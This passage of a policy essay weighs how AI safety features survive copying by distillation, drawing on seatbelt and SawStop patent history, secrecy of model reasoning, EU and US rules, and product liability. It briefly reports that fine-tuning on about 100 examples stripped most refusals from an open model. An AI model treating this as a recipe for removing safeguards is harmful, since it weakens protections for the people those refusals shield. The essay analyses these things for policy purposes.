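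Volvo's open patent made the belt easy to copy but didn't get people to wear it. American rules required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from 1968, yet only about 14% of people were using belts in the early 1980s. Usage rose after states began to require belt use, starting with New York in 1984, and is now about 90%.

SawStop kept its patents. Its table saws carry a small electrical signal in the blade, which changes when skin touches the metal. A spring then pushes an aluminium block into the teeth and stops the blade in about five milliseconds, usually leaving a nick instead of an amputation. When Bosch began selling a saw in the United States that used a different mechanism for the same purpose, SawStop complained of patent infringement. In 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred the Bosch saw from import, so American buyers lost access to a safer saw.

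SawStop can argue that patents paid for the invention. Before its founder, Steve Gass, started making saws, he offered licences to the big toolmakers, who turned him down. They objected to the royalty and to the cost of redesigning their saws, so free patents might not have persuaded them either. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up a key patent if American regulators made this kind of protection compulsory. A similar bargain could work for AI, with a developer letting competitors use its safeguard when the law requires them to have one.

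### What secrecy hides

The first and third remedies in the table conflict because hiding a model's reasoning slows copiers but can also hide the explanation for a refusal. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to work through its written safety policies before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. A student model that sees only "I can't help with that" gets the decision but not the reasons for it. The licensee has the same problem, since the drawing specifies 12 mm but leaves out the cracked pipe that explains the figure.

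Secrecy also affects researchers who aren't building a rival. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, which some prominent early research had relied on.

The restrictions can even stop a copier from collecting refusals. Zhang's team had to send o1-mini thousands of harmful prompts to get them. A company that tried this today could easily lose its account, and OpenAI's terms would generally forbid it to train a competing model on the answers. The rules have no exception for refusals, even though they are the one kind of answer the original developer should want a rival to copy.

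Developers could reduce the conflict by separating the two kinds of information. They could keep hiding the reasoning behind programming and scientific answers but license a collection of refusals, with explanations, to anyone who wants it. They could also publish accident reports and the reasons for particular limits, as long as these don't show how to get around the limits. Some reasons will have to stay private, because explaining why an answer is dangerous can reveal part of the answer.

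### Requiring safety from every seller

Governments don't need to prove copying if they set the same safety requirements for every product. The UL 2272 standard for hoverboards and the rules for generic medicines both work this way. A buyer of a robot arm cares whether it stops in 20 cm or 35 cm, regardless of who designed it.

For robots, much of the law already exists. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It requires importers to check that the manufacturer has assessed a machine's safety, and gives a manufacturer's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a way that creates or increases a hazard. These rules are hard to enforce because inspectors have to buy products and test them, and counterfeiters print fake certificates instead of paying for real ones as honest manufacturers do.

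The EU AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, including models built by distillation, to document them, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Distillation can produce similar abilities with less computing, so a copy might fall below this threshold when the original is above it, although the European Commission can also designate models below it.

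Companies that modify somebody else's model usually don't become responsible for it as providers. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, they generally do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Guo and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 100 examples, five times each. If each example is 200 tokens long, that is 100,000 tokens of training. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion, or 50 million times as many as Guo and colleagues used, to reach the threshold.

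The threshold reasonably spares small companies from filing paperwork whenever they adapt a model, but computing power is a poor measure of how much safety is lost. The Commission could also require anyone who sells a modified model to repeat the original's refusal tests and publish the results.

American proposals have a similar gap. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would require safety frameworks and twice-yearly outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill covers only the largest frontier developers, so a small company selling a distilled copy could be exempt.

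Courts can hold smaller sellers liable. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a man who injured his hand on a Ryobi saw, after his lawyers argued that it should have had a device like SawStop's. A court could treat a copy that lacks the original's refusals or force limits the same way if the original shows that the feature was practical. The EU's new product liability directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026, and it can make importers and substantial modifiers liable. It exempts free and open-source software that people supply outside a business, which would probably include many of the altered models on Hugging Face. Lawsuits also come after the injury, and they achieve little when the seller is anonymous or bankrupt.

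Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is beyond most of these measures.

| Measure | Effect on a downloaded model that somebody runs privately |
|---|---|
| Defences against distillation | None once the copy exists |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Lasts until the user supplies the missing knowledge |
| Training that resists later changes | Lasts until somebody finds a form of retraining that works |
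| Open specifications and tools | Depends on whether the user wants them |
| Certification and import rules | None |
| EU duties on modifiers | None for purely personal use |
| Liability and criminal law | Apply only if somebody traces the harm to the user |

Only the developer can do much about private use, and has to do it before releasing the weights.
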